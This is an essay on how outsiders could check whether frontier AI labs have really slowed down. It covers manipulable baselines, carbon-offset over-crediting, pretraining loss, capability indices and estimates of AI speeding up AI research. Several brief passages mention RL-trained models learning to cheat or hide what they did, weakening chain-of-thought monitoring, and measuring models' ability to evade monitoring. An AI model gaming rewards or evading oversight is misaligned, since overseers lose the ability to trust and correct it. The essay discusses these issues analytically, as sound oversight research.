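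Outsiders see only that the cycle took 19 weeks. If they don't know whether the lab was still planning on 26 weeks or had already moved to 13, the cycle could have finished anywhere from seven weeks early to six weeks late, and they can't tell whether the lab hurried or held back. When AI barely affected the length of a cycle, the last cycle was a decent guide to the next plan. It becomes a worse guide as AI does more of the research, so outsiders need some estimate of how much AI is speeding that research up.

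### How a lab could manipulate a private baseline

The simplest way to exaggerate a slowdown is to plan an unrealistically short development cycle. If the hypothetical lab writes down 10 weeks when its engineers expect 13, its 19-week cycle will look 47% slower than planned instead of 32%. This can happen without anyone lying, because managers often set tight deadlines to speed up work, and a real delay looks bigger when measured from a deadline that nobody expected to meet.

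A lab could also choose its baseline afterwards. Suppose that its last three cycles took 30, 26 and 13 weeks. A 19-week cycle is 32% slower than the latest one but 21% faster than the average of all three, and the lab can pick whichever comparison suits its audience. Similarly, if nobody recorded when a training run was supposed to start, the lab can later pick an early date to make the run look delayed. Setting the baseline in advance would prevent both.

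It is harder to prevent a lab from moving work to a stage of development that nobody is measuring. A lab that has promised only to delay pretraining can use the spare chips and staff for reinforcement learning on its existing model, so its best model still improves while it keeps its promise. The AI Futures Project notes that even under a ban on all frontier training, companies could stockpile data for later runs. Under a looser limit on research compute, they could pay an outside firm to do some of the reinforcement learning and send back the results.

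Dean and Larsen (2026) warn in the full version of the compute proposal that some of this could happen without any plan to deceive. A researcher whose project could count as either capabilities or safety work will usually have a reason to prefer one label.

### Inflated baselines in carbon offsets

Carbon markets have had this problem for years. Under REDD+, an international scheme for protecting tropical forests, a project's developer predicts how much forest would disappear without the project. The project earns carbon credits for the difference between that prediction and what actually disappears. Companies buy the credits to offset their emissions.

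If the developer of a conservation project predicts that 100 hectares of forest will be cleared and only 50 are, the project gets credit for saving 50. But if only 60 would have been cleared without the project, it saved only 10. Nobody can observe how much would have been cleared without it. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023) describes how the prediction can go wrong if economic or political conditions change after someone makes it, or if people who profit from selling credits inflate it.

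Over-crediting is normal. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects of several types, which had received credits for almost a billion tons of emissions. They estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions. The figure was 25% for projects to prevent deforestation, and they found no statistically significant reduction from wind power.

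A study in *Science* the following year found that about 35 million of the 228 million credits from 52 forest projects corresponded to real reductions, according to Asianet Newsable's *Study reveals most forest based carbon credits lack real climate impact*. Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets* reports that 19% of the projects achieved the reductions they had reported.

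Inflated baselines explain much of this, but not all. Probst and colleagues blame unrealistic assumptions, favourable data, poor methods and adverse selection. Adverse selection arises here because the projects most eager for credits are often those that would have gone ahead anyway. AI labs could produce the same effect without inflating their baselines, because the delays that are easiest to announce and require the least sacrifice are the ones that would have happened anyway.

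The size of the inflation is disputed. One well-known analysis found that only 6.1% of the credits it examined reflected reduced deforestation. *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023) replies that the analysis used wrong figures for the projects' own baselines. For one project in Peru, it used 125,561 hectares of expected deforestation when the correct figure was 21,983. The corrections raise the share of real credits by 62%, to only about 10%. The critics could find these errors because they had the projects' baselines to check against. Nobody could check an AI lab's claimed delay this way today, because there is no published development schedule to compare it with.

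There is much less evidence on how to reduce the inflation. Independent audits were not enough, since developers had to pass one before they received any credits. The auditors applied standards that let developers choose the methods and data that suited them. Evaluators inside an AI lab would have the same trouble if they checked only that the lab had subtracted one date from another correctly, and not where the planned date came from.

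More precise measurement does not seem to be enough. Projects that destroy HFC-23, an industrial waste gas, did best in the review, at 68%, but projects that destroy another industrial gas, SF6, reached only 16%. Comparisons made after the fact, for instance with similar land outside a project, have exposed inflated baselines. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2025) brings together six such evaluations, covering 44 projects. These evaluations can detect an inflated baseline only after the credits exist. They would also be difficult to copy for AI, because there are few frontier labs and each affects the others.

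I would not take 16% as an estimate of how much of a lab's reported delay is real. Forest developers earn money for every credit, but labs aren't paid for each week they wait, and a lab may want investors to think that a delay was small. It would also be wrong to dismiss a delay entirely because the lab exaggerated it. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reports that developers oversold credits tenfold, largely because they overestimated the risk to the forests, but that many of the projects still slowed deforestation.

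### Which baseline to use

The right baseline for judging whether a lab kept a promise or gave something up is its own plan, preferably one written before it had any reason to impress anyone. The past trend is the right baseline for judging how much time governments and the public have to adapt. People who had 26 weeks to get used to each new model and now have 19 are worse off, regardless of what the lab gave up. Rivals' pace is the right baseline for a lab's claim that slowing down is hurting its competitive position.

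None of the three baselines can show whether safety work is keeping up, although that is Amodei's stated reason for pacing. Checking that requires comparing the development cycle with the time safety work takes. Suppose the invented lab needs 22 weeks to align, test and secure each new model. Its old 26-week cycle left four weeks to spare. Its 19-week cycle is three weeks too short, even though the lab has slowed down by almost a third compared with its plan. If AI also sped up the safety work, so that it took 16 weeks, the 19-week cycle would be long enough.

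Nobody knows how much extra time is needed. Amodei hoped in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that making it very small will take many years. The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable late in the process, when the dangers are greater and more capable AIs can help with alignment, but that holding capabilities research to a fixed share of compute would provide most of the extra time early.

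The pace of development is an imperfect guide to risk, as the group acknowledges. Ideally, the group would have outside assessors estimate the risk directly and hold each company below a limit, but it worries that companies would pressure the assessors. In the meantime, a lab that delays a training run for safety could at least say what work it has to finish before the run starts, and later report whether it did.

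## Measuring speed by pretraining loss and capability scores

A baseline is of little use without a measure of how fast the models are improving. The most familiar measure is training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it roughly from a lab's chips and data centres, but it misses gains in efficiency. If a lab finds a training method that gets equally good results from half the calculation, and uses as much compute as before, its next model will be as good as if it had doubled its compute under the old method, but a chart of its compute will stay flat. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

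The labs have started to discuss measuring the models themselves, by how well they predict text or score on tests. OpenAI published its prediction figures in late November, and Anthropic followed in early December. The companies disagree about what the figures are useful for.

### What pretraining loss is

Pretraining loss is a number for how badly a pretrained model predicts text that it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. Take the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Then do the same for every token in the test text, and average the results. For a text of *N* tokens:

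loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

Each *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If every *p* were 1, the loss would be zero.

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, their negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss is the average of these, 0.84. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which here is 2.32. This means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 2.32 tokens. People often say "perplexity" when they mean the loss, and OpenAI's chart uses the term "log-perplexity", which is the loss.

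Predicting text and compressing it are equivalent problems, because a program that can guess most of a text needs to store very little to rebuild it. Pachocki (2026) builds on this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that the many techniques labs use mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training one very good compressor, so anyone who wants to follow AI progress should follow that compressor's progress.

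There is a decent argument for this from information theory. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model late in pretraining can learn about three bits of information from each token. In RL on long tasks, where the model finds out only at the end whether it succeeded, it may learn less than one bit from 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that RL makes models very good at the tasks they practise, while pretraining gives them abilities in thousands of areas that nobody had in mind. If so, pretraining loss tracks the part of progress most likely to surprise people. Ord adds that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that the real difference may matter less than the ratio suggests.

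### OpenAI's figures and the proposed common limits

OpenAI's post gives the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on code from the company's own codebase, which it holds out of training. Public benchmarks tend to leak onto the internet and from there into training data, so a model can do well on them because it has seen the answers. Private code avoids most of that problem. OpenAI had already relied on it while developing GPT-4.5, according to the machine-learning tools company Weights & Biases.

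According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities for the correct token (strictly, geometric means) of 37%, 40% and 47%. Letting a model reason before it answers does not lower its loss, so the figures describe the pretrained model before the lab adds anything to it.

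Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, as the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the chart came out. In the post, Pachocki predicts further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, and admits that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

That uncertainty is the reason for the proposal that came with the data. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal in full. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and to commit to not crossing each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI's own tests suggest is getting less reliable.

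The post, which Altman called the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, contains no limit. Pachocki named a window in which to expect trouble but didn't propose stopping once it was reached, and several OpenAI employees soon said that the company was not making a specific proposal. The idea does improve on most of the year's statements in one respect, because if labs ever adopted a numerical limit, an outsider with access to the measurements could tell whether a lab had crossed it.

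### The steep fall since February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's most advanced internal model out of the fit, so the steeper line does not depend on an unreleased system.

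With these rates, a delay can be converted into loss:

- six weeks at the new rate: 0.156 × 6/52 = 0.018
- time needed to gain 0.018 at the old rate: 0.018 / 0.022 = 0.82 years, or about ten months

By this measure, a lab that gave up six weeks of progress in late 2026 lost as much as OpenAI used to gain in ten months. Ord estimates that GPT-4.5 took ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. Six weeks of progress at the late-2026 rate lowers loss by roughly half that amount.

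Pachocki's window is close at the new pace. A lab at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about 20 weeks and 0.68 in about 27, compared with two and a half to four years at the old pace. The labs may have only months to negotiate a limit before the first model reaches that window.

Applying this rate to Anthropic's six-week delay gives an idea of scale. It does not measure what Anthropic gave up, because the rate comes from OpenAI's models and OpenAI's test.

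The old rate of 0.022 a year is also an odd baseline, because OpenAI's loss fell unevenly. It dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than the fitted line gives for the whole period up to February 2026, and then hardly moved. Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI soon retired. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5 more than a year afterwards, so some of this year's fall only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached.

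The size of the acceleration depends heavily on where the baseline starts, and a longer baseline makes it smaller, though still large. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 this autumn, loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or 0.043 a year. The new rate is between three and four times that, so six weeks at the new rate equals about five months at the longer-term average, instead of ten.

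### Explanations for the break

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that METR should have considered a dull explanation first. (The Shortform is a thread on LessWrong, a forum where much of this argument has taken place.) OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then it fixed the problem, and applied two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. Brockman described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, in much these terms, and Spud's date matches the bend in METR's chart. On this account the steep line is OpenAI catching up, and it will flatten when the backlog runs out.

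gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, only that other explanations have to beat it. That seems fair. It also matters for judging a slowdown, because a lab whose backlog ran out in 2027 would show the same flattening curve as a lab that had decided to hold back.

Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. Ord worries that the shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI says the amount of held-out data is small. Another possible source of error is a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another, with a larger vocabulary, from GPT-4o on. A larger vocabulary generally means longer tokens, which are harder to guess. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o and its successors look worse relative to GPT-4 than they should, and part of the long plateau comes from the tokenizer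 change.

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods. Results on a second, larger body of text would show whether the bend is specific to OpenAI's code. The start and end dates of each pretraining run would be even more useful for judging a delay, because a model can be released many months after pretraining.

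### Capability indices

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known index of combined benchmark results. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, and METR has its own, the MCI.

A lab can't simply average the benchmarks, because models take different ones and some are much harder than others. The usual solution comes from educational testing. A statistician assumes that each model has an ability *C*, that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and that

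expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

and then finds the values that best fit all the known results together. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points more able should score 73%, and one 20 points more able 88%.

An index has the advantage of measuring the finished model, including everything the lab did after pretraining. But its units come from the formula, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be as large in practice as a rise from 140 to 150. The result also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration on four measures of capability and found it on three, around the time labs adopted reasoning models and used RL more heavily. On the fourth, an index based on the WeirdML V2 set of machine-learning puzzles, a single straight line fitted best. Those puzzles allow a model only five attempts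 and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL training has not concentrated on.

Capability indices also stop separating the leading models once those models get nearly everything right on the benchmarks, while pretraining loss has no such limit in sight. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

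OpenAI's pretraining loss and capability scores began improving faster at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) breaks down the ECI by company and finds that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled too, but only in late 2025. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in 2024, so anyone tracking loss alone would have missed the speed-up. In 2026 the loss began to fall about seven times as fast, but neither the ECI nor the MCI showed a corresponding change in trend.

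METR researchers offered a possible explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and its capability measures on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they benefit from writing more output tokens. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the strength of the pretrained model and how well it uses long reasoning, so a jump in one need not produce an equal jump in the score. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

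### Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss

Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why loss was a poor measure, and on 4 December Jared Kaplan did both. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) thanks Pachocki for sharing data that labs rarely reveal. He calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

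The most serious is that loss takes no account of RL. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the examples that Kaplan uses, with scores on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
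| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026) cites the same pair in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* and credits RL with much of the gain. GPT-4.5 had clearly the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored below both o1 and o3.

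If the labs had agreed in early 2024 not to let pretraining loss fall below 0.89, the limit would have allowed GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but prohibited GPT-4.5, a weaker model than o1 or o3. OpenAI could have complied with the agreement and still gone through the fastest improvement in its history up to that point.

Loss can still be a useful measure, but Pachocki's critics and defenders mostly agree that it cannot be the only one. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and a limit on a capability index could catch gains that a limit on loss would miss.

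Kaplan also objects that a lab can change the loss by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. A lab boasting about its progress wants a low loss, while one that is subject to a limit, or wants to look as if it is slowing down, wants a high one. To raise its loss, a lab could train on less code of the kind in the test, or stop pretraining early and teach the model the same material at a later stage that nobody measures. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks it is surely easy to raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives, but agrees that a lab could trivially raise it by sabotaging a model's performance on one particular body of text.

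Kaplan's last objection is that if labs may not improve pretraining beyond some point, they will put more effort into RL, which could be more dangerous. A model rewarded for results can learn to get them by cheating, or by hiding what it did. Lorica reports a related worry from the same post, that labs would spend the waiting time finding better ways to train and would have those improvements ready to use when the limit ended.

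Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to estimate how much progress would continue despite a limit on loss. It studies open-weight models, which anyone can download, because outsiders can measure their loss directly. Among open-weight reasoning models, the ECI at a given loss has been rising 52% as fast as the best open-weight models have improved overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The estimate is similar whether loss is measured on code, web pages or a mixture.

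If the same holds for the largest labs, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may well not hold, especially once a limit leaves later training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Labs would then presumably find more gains there than they do now, and the limit would slow them by less than half. Even so, halving the pace of AI would be a far bigger slowdown than anything a lab has reported. Kaplan's objections show that some progress would continue despite a limit on loss, but they don't show that the limit would have no effect.

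### Why two labs' losses can't be compared directly

Kaplan's post shows Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models, next to OpenAI's. The curves don't show which lab is ahead. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, only their shapes are comparable, because each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

Loss is an average per token, so it isn't directly comparable between labs that split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a piece of code equally well, so that the negative log probabilities add up to 900 for both. If one lab splits the code into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, they report losses of 0.90 and 0.69. Under a rule that no lab's loss may fall below 0.70, the second lab would already be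 in violation while the first still had room to improve its model.

Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, and OpenAI's employees were right that the adjustment isn't hard. Davidmanheim complained that other people shouldn't have had to point out that OpenAI's proposed rule needed adjusting to be fair to Anthropic.

The difference in test text is harder to deal with, because a model can be good at predicting one company's code and mediocre at predicting another's. Magnusson and colleagues (2023) built *Paloma*, a benchmark of 546 domains of English text and code, because researchers had been assuming that loss on one body of text would extrapolate to others. Ivanov's result suggests that the choice of text may affect trends in loss less than levels of loss. The labs could agree on a common text, but someone would then have to keep it secret from all of them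 and run the test, which is a verification problem.

Even the slopes can differ between labs for the same improvement. If both models in the example improve so that the total falls from 900 to 810, one lab's loss drops by 0.09 and the other's by 0.07. It is safer to compare the date at which each curve bends, or how many times steeper it becomes, because neither depends on the units.

### How a slowdown would look on the curves

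We can use the invented lab from the discussion of baselines, which trains a new model every 26 weeks, to estimate how large a slowdown would have to be before anyone could see it. We assume that its loss falls at OpenAI's new rate of 0.003 a week, and that individual models typically land about 0.01 above or below the trend because they differ in size and purpose. The real scatter is probably larger, since GPT-4.5 and o3 came out within two months of each other and their losses differed by 0.026. With a scatter of 0.01, the gap between two models has a typical error of about 0.014.

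If the lab delays one model by six weeks, that model's loss is 0.018 higher than the old trend would give for its release date. This is barely larger than the error, so it could be chance. If the lab adds six weeks to each of four generations, the last model arrives 24 weeks late with a loss 0.072 above the old trend, five times the error. A lasting change of pace would be obvious from the curve after about two years, but a single delay like Anthropic's could easily be mistaken for random variation.

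Capability indices have the same weakness. METR's graph of Anthropic's internal index shows a trend of about 29 points a year, so six weeks of progress is 3.3 points, roughly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.6 Sonnet. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with only public models, only the Opus models and several other selections, and got noticeably different impressions of how sharply progress had changed. With that much freedom in choosing the models, the index could not reliably show a 3-point shortfall.

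A loss curve plotted by release date also doesn't show whether a lab delayed training or delayed release. If OpenAI held a finished model for six weeks before launch, the point would move right by as much as if it had started training six weeks late. Either way, the evidence arrives late. gw cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three or four months, so a run that Anthropic starts in January could not add a point to the chart before about April.

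The two measures are more useful together than alone. If a lab's loss stopped falling while its index kept rising, as happened at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, a claim to have slowed down would apply only to pretraining, since progress would be continuing elsewhere. If loss kept falling and the index kept rising at their old rates for a year after a lab announced that it was pacing itself, the lab could hardly claim to have slowed relative to its past. It might still have slowed relative to a faster plan, but curves of finished models can't show that. If both measures flattened, the lab would have slowed, but outsiders would still need to find out whether it had chosen to or had run out of ideas or chips.

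Kaplan instead proposes tracking models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others for this purpose. Tracking models' ability to evade monitoring fits the reasons for pacing, because a lab could then show that its oversight was keeping up even if its models were improving quickly. AI's effect on research matters because it determines how fast an unrestrained lab would now be going, but measuring it requires data on how the lab's researchers work, which tests of a finished model can't provide.

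## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

Anyone judging a slowdown without the lab's plan has to guess how fast the lab would otherwise have gone, which now depends heavily on how much AI speeds up its research. If AI has doubled a lab's pace since last year, the lab loses as much progress by stopping work for six weeks now as it would have lost by stopping for twelve weeks then.

The cause of a speedup matters as well as its size. A lab that sped up by hiring or clearing a backlog may return to its old pace without choosing to slow down. If AI caused the speedup, the pace will probably rise again with the next model, so the lab would have to hold back just to keep its pace steady.

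### From faster tasks to faster models

It is easy to confuse three quantities:

- A task speed-up is how much sooner a person finishes a piece of work, such as a program, with AI's help.
- A research speed-up is how much faster a lab finds better ways to train models.
- A capability speed-up is how much faster the lab's models improve.

A large task speed-up can produce only a small capability speed-up. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and the other half deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. A week's work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 weeks, so the researcher gets 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as much done. Even if the coding took no time, the researcher would get at most twice as much done.

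Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally. If compute stays the same, the research speed-up is the square root of the labour speed-up, so a labour speed-up of 1.8 makes research about 1.35 times as fast. Models improve through both better methods and more training compute. If each supplies half the growth and only the methods arrive faster, the capability speed-up is (1.35 + 1)/2, so models improve about 17% faster even though coding has become ten times faster.

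Cotra works through the same steps in reverse. For AI to double the rate of capability progress, the lab must find better methods perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range slightly to 2 to 3 and squares it, which gives a labour speed-up of 4 to 9, then raises the result to perhaps 10 because a faster lab uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal Slack polls in October, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because staff voted with emoji and Cotra's result depends on an assumed exponent. But it does show that a twelvefold speedup in individual work is compatible with a twofold speedup in model progress.

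Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. One commenter on Kwa's post suggested that making code easier to produce lets people test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. If so, much of the extra code is worth less than the code people used to write by hand.

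### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside estimate of a capability speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also studied internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It accepted free tokens but no payment.

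METR saw far more than outsiders normally do. A passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists metrics on pretraining and RL, and forecasts for a future model. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR relied on records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

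The evidence that Anthropic let METR publish is mainly the company's capability index, the AECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

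The range of 1.3 to 3 is therefore a judgment informed by evidence the public can't see, although people quote it as if it were a statistical confidence interval.

The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic never released. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue from the public models alone that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace. Even with the internal models included, dprkay found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times as steep fits well if one leaves out the Sonnet models. That would noticeably change a baseline, because a past jump is of little use for predicting progress next quarter.

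The Associated Press reported the finding alongside Amodei's call for slower development, under the headline *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The contrast is fair, but METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so the company could still have been going slower than it had planned. If the finding is right, however, Anthropic had not slowed down by October in the sense that matters to people trying to keep up with its models.

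### What Anthropic redacted

METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. For example, readers learn that METR found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration, but not what evidence it based this on.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the information could speed up other developers. This is a respectable reason, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down. But the redactions also leave the public relying on METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made the work harder to check.

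METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic stopped that check before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. This omission matters more for pacing than any redaction. Anthropic has since said that it moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work. An independent record of how it used its compute would have been a good starting point for judging what that transfer changed.

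### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this judgment substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

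The rate of capability progress nearly doubled before, in April 2024, when the best score on Epoch AI's index began rising 90% faster. AI did much less of the research then than it does now, so a doubling alone is weak evidence that AI is the cause. The recent acceleration may also look larger than it is because Anthropic had been improving relatively slowly before late 2025, as Brinsa points out.

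METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. That still leaves the compute used for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the argument is that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

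software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If labour and R&D compute both triple, progress triples, but if only labour had tripled, progress would have risen by a factor of about 1.8 (3^0.55). Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the extra R&D compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

Part of this disagreement is about words. If AI makes experiments so worthwhile that Anthropic buys more chips, one can credit the resulting progress to AI or to the chips. The total is the same, so the split matters little to an outsider who only wants a baseline for next quarter. It matters more for choosing what to restrict. If progress depends more on R&D compute, limiting that compute would slow a lab more, and making researchers wait before using a new model would slow it less.

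### OpenAI's research tasks

In November OpenAI published its own measurements of how coding agents are accelerating its research. For delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimated that agents completed 46% without anyone stepping in during October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

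AI agents' success varies widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks (writing the software that runs a trained model).

A success rate is not a speed-up, but a rough conversion is possible. Take a three-hour task, and suppose that briefing the agent and checking its work costs a researcher half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. The average time is:

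- in March: 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours, or 1.07 times as fast as without an agent
- in October: 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, or 1.4 times as fast

If such tasks make up half of the researcher's work, the October figure means the researcher gets about 17% more done overall. This estimate is probably too low, because failed attempts often produce something useful and agents can do work that nobody would otherwise have done. Still, the actual gain may be much smaller than "nearly half of research tasks" suggests.

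OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, which could have a large effect on the overall success rate. For example, if researchers delegated only monitoring and inference coding, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 40% of the tasks would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

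OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means a team with agents and 60% of its people is worth as much as the full team without agents, so the agents multiply its labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Anthropic's staff put the multiplier at 12. The tools at the two companies surely don't differ by a factor of seven, so much of the gap must come from how each company asked the question.

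Researchers at OpenAI complained about the agents' judgment and said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. If agents start to supply ideas as well as code, they will ease one of the bottlenecks that keep faster work on individual tasks from leading to faster improvement in the models.

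### Self-reports, selected tasks and company data

Anthropic has also published a measure of how much of its research Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic weights tasks by the human time they take and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

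| Evidence | What it measures | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Slack polls | Task speed-up | About 12 times | Informal self-reports |
| Anthropic's merged code | Amount of code | 8 times as much | More code may not mean more research |
| Anthropic's index of work led by Claude | Share of research work | 26%, from under 1% | Claude supplies some of the ratings |
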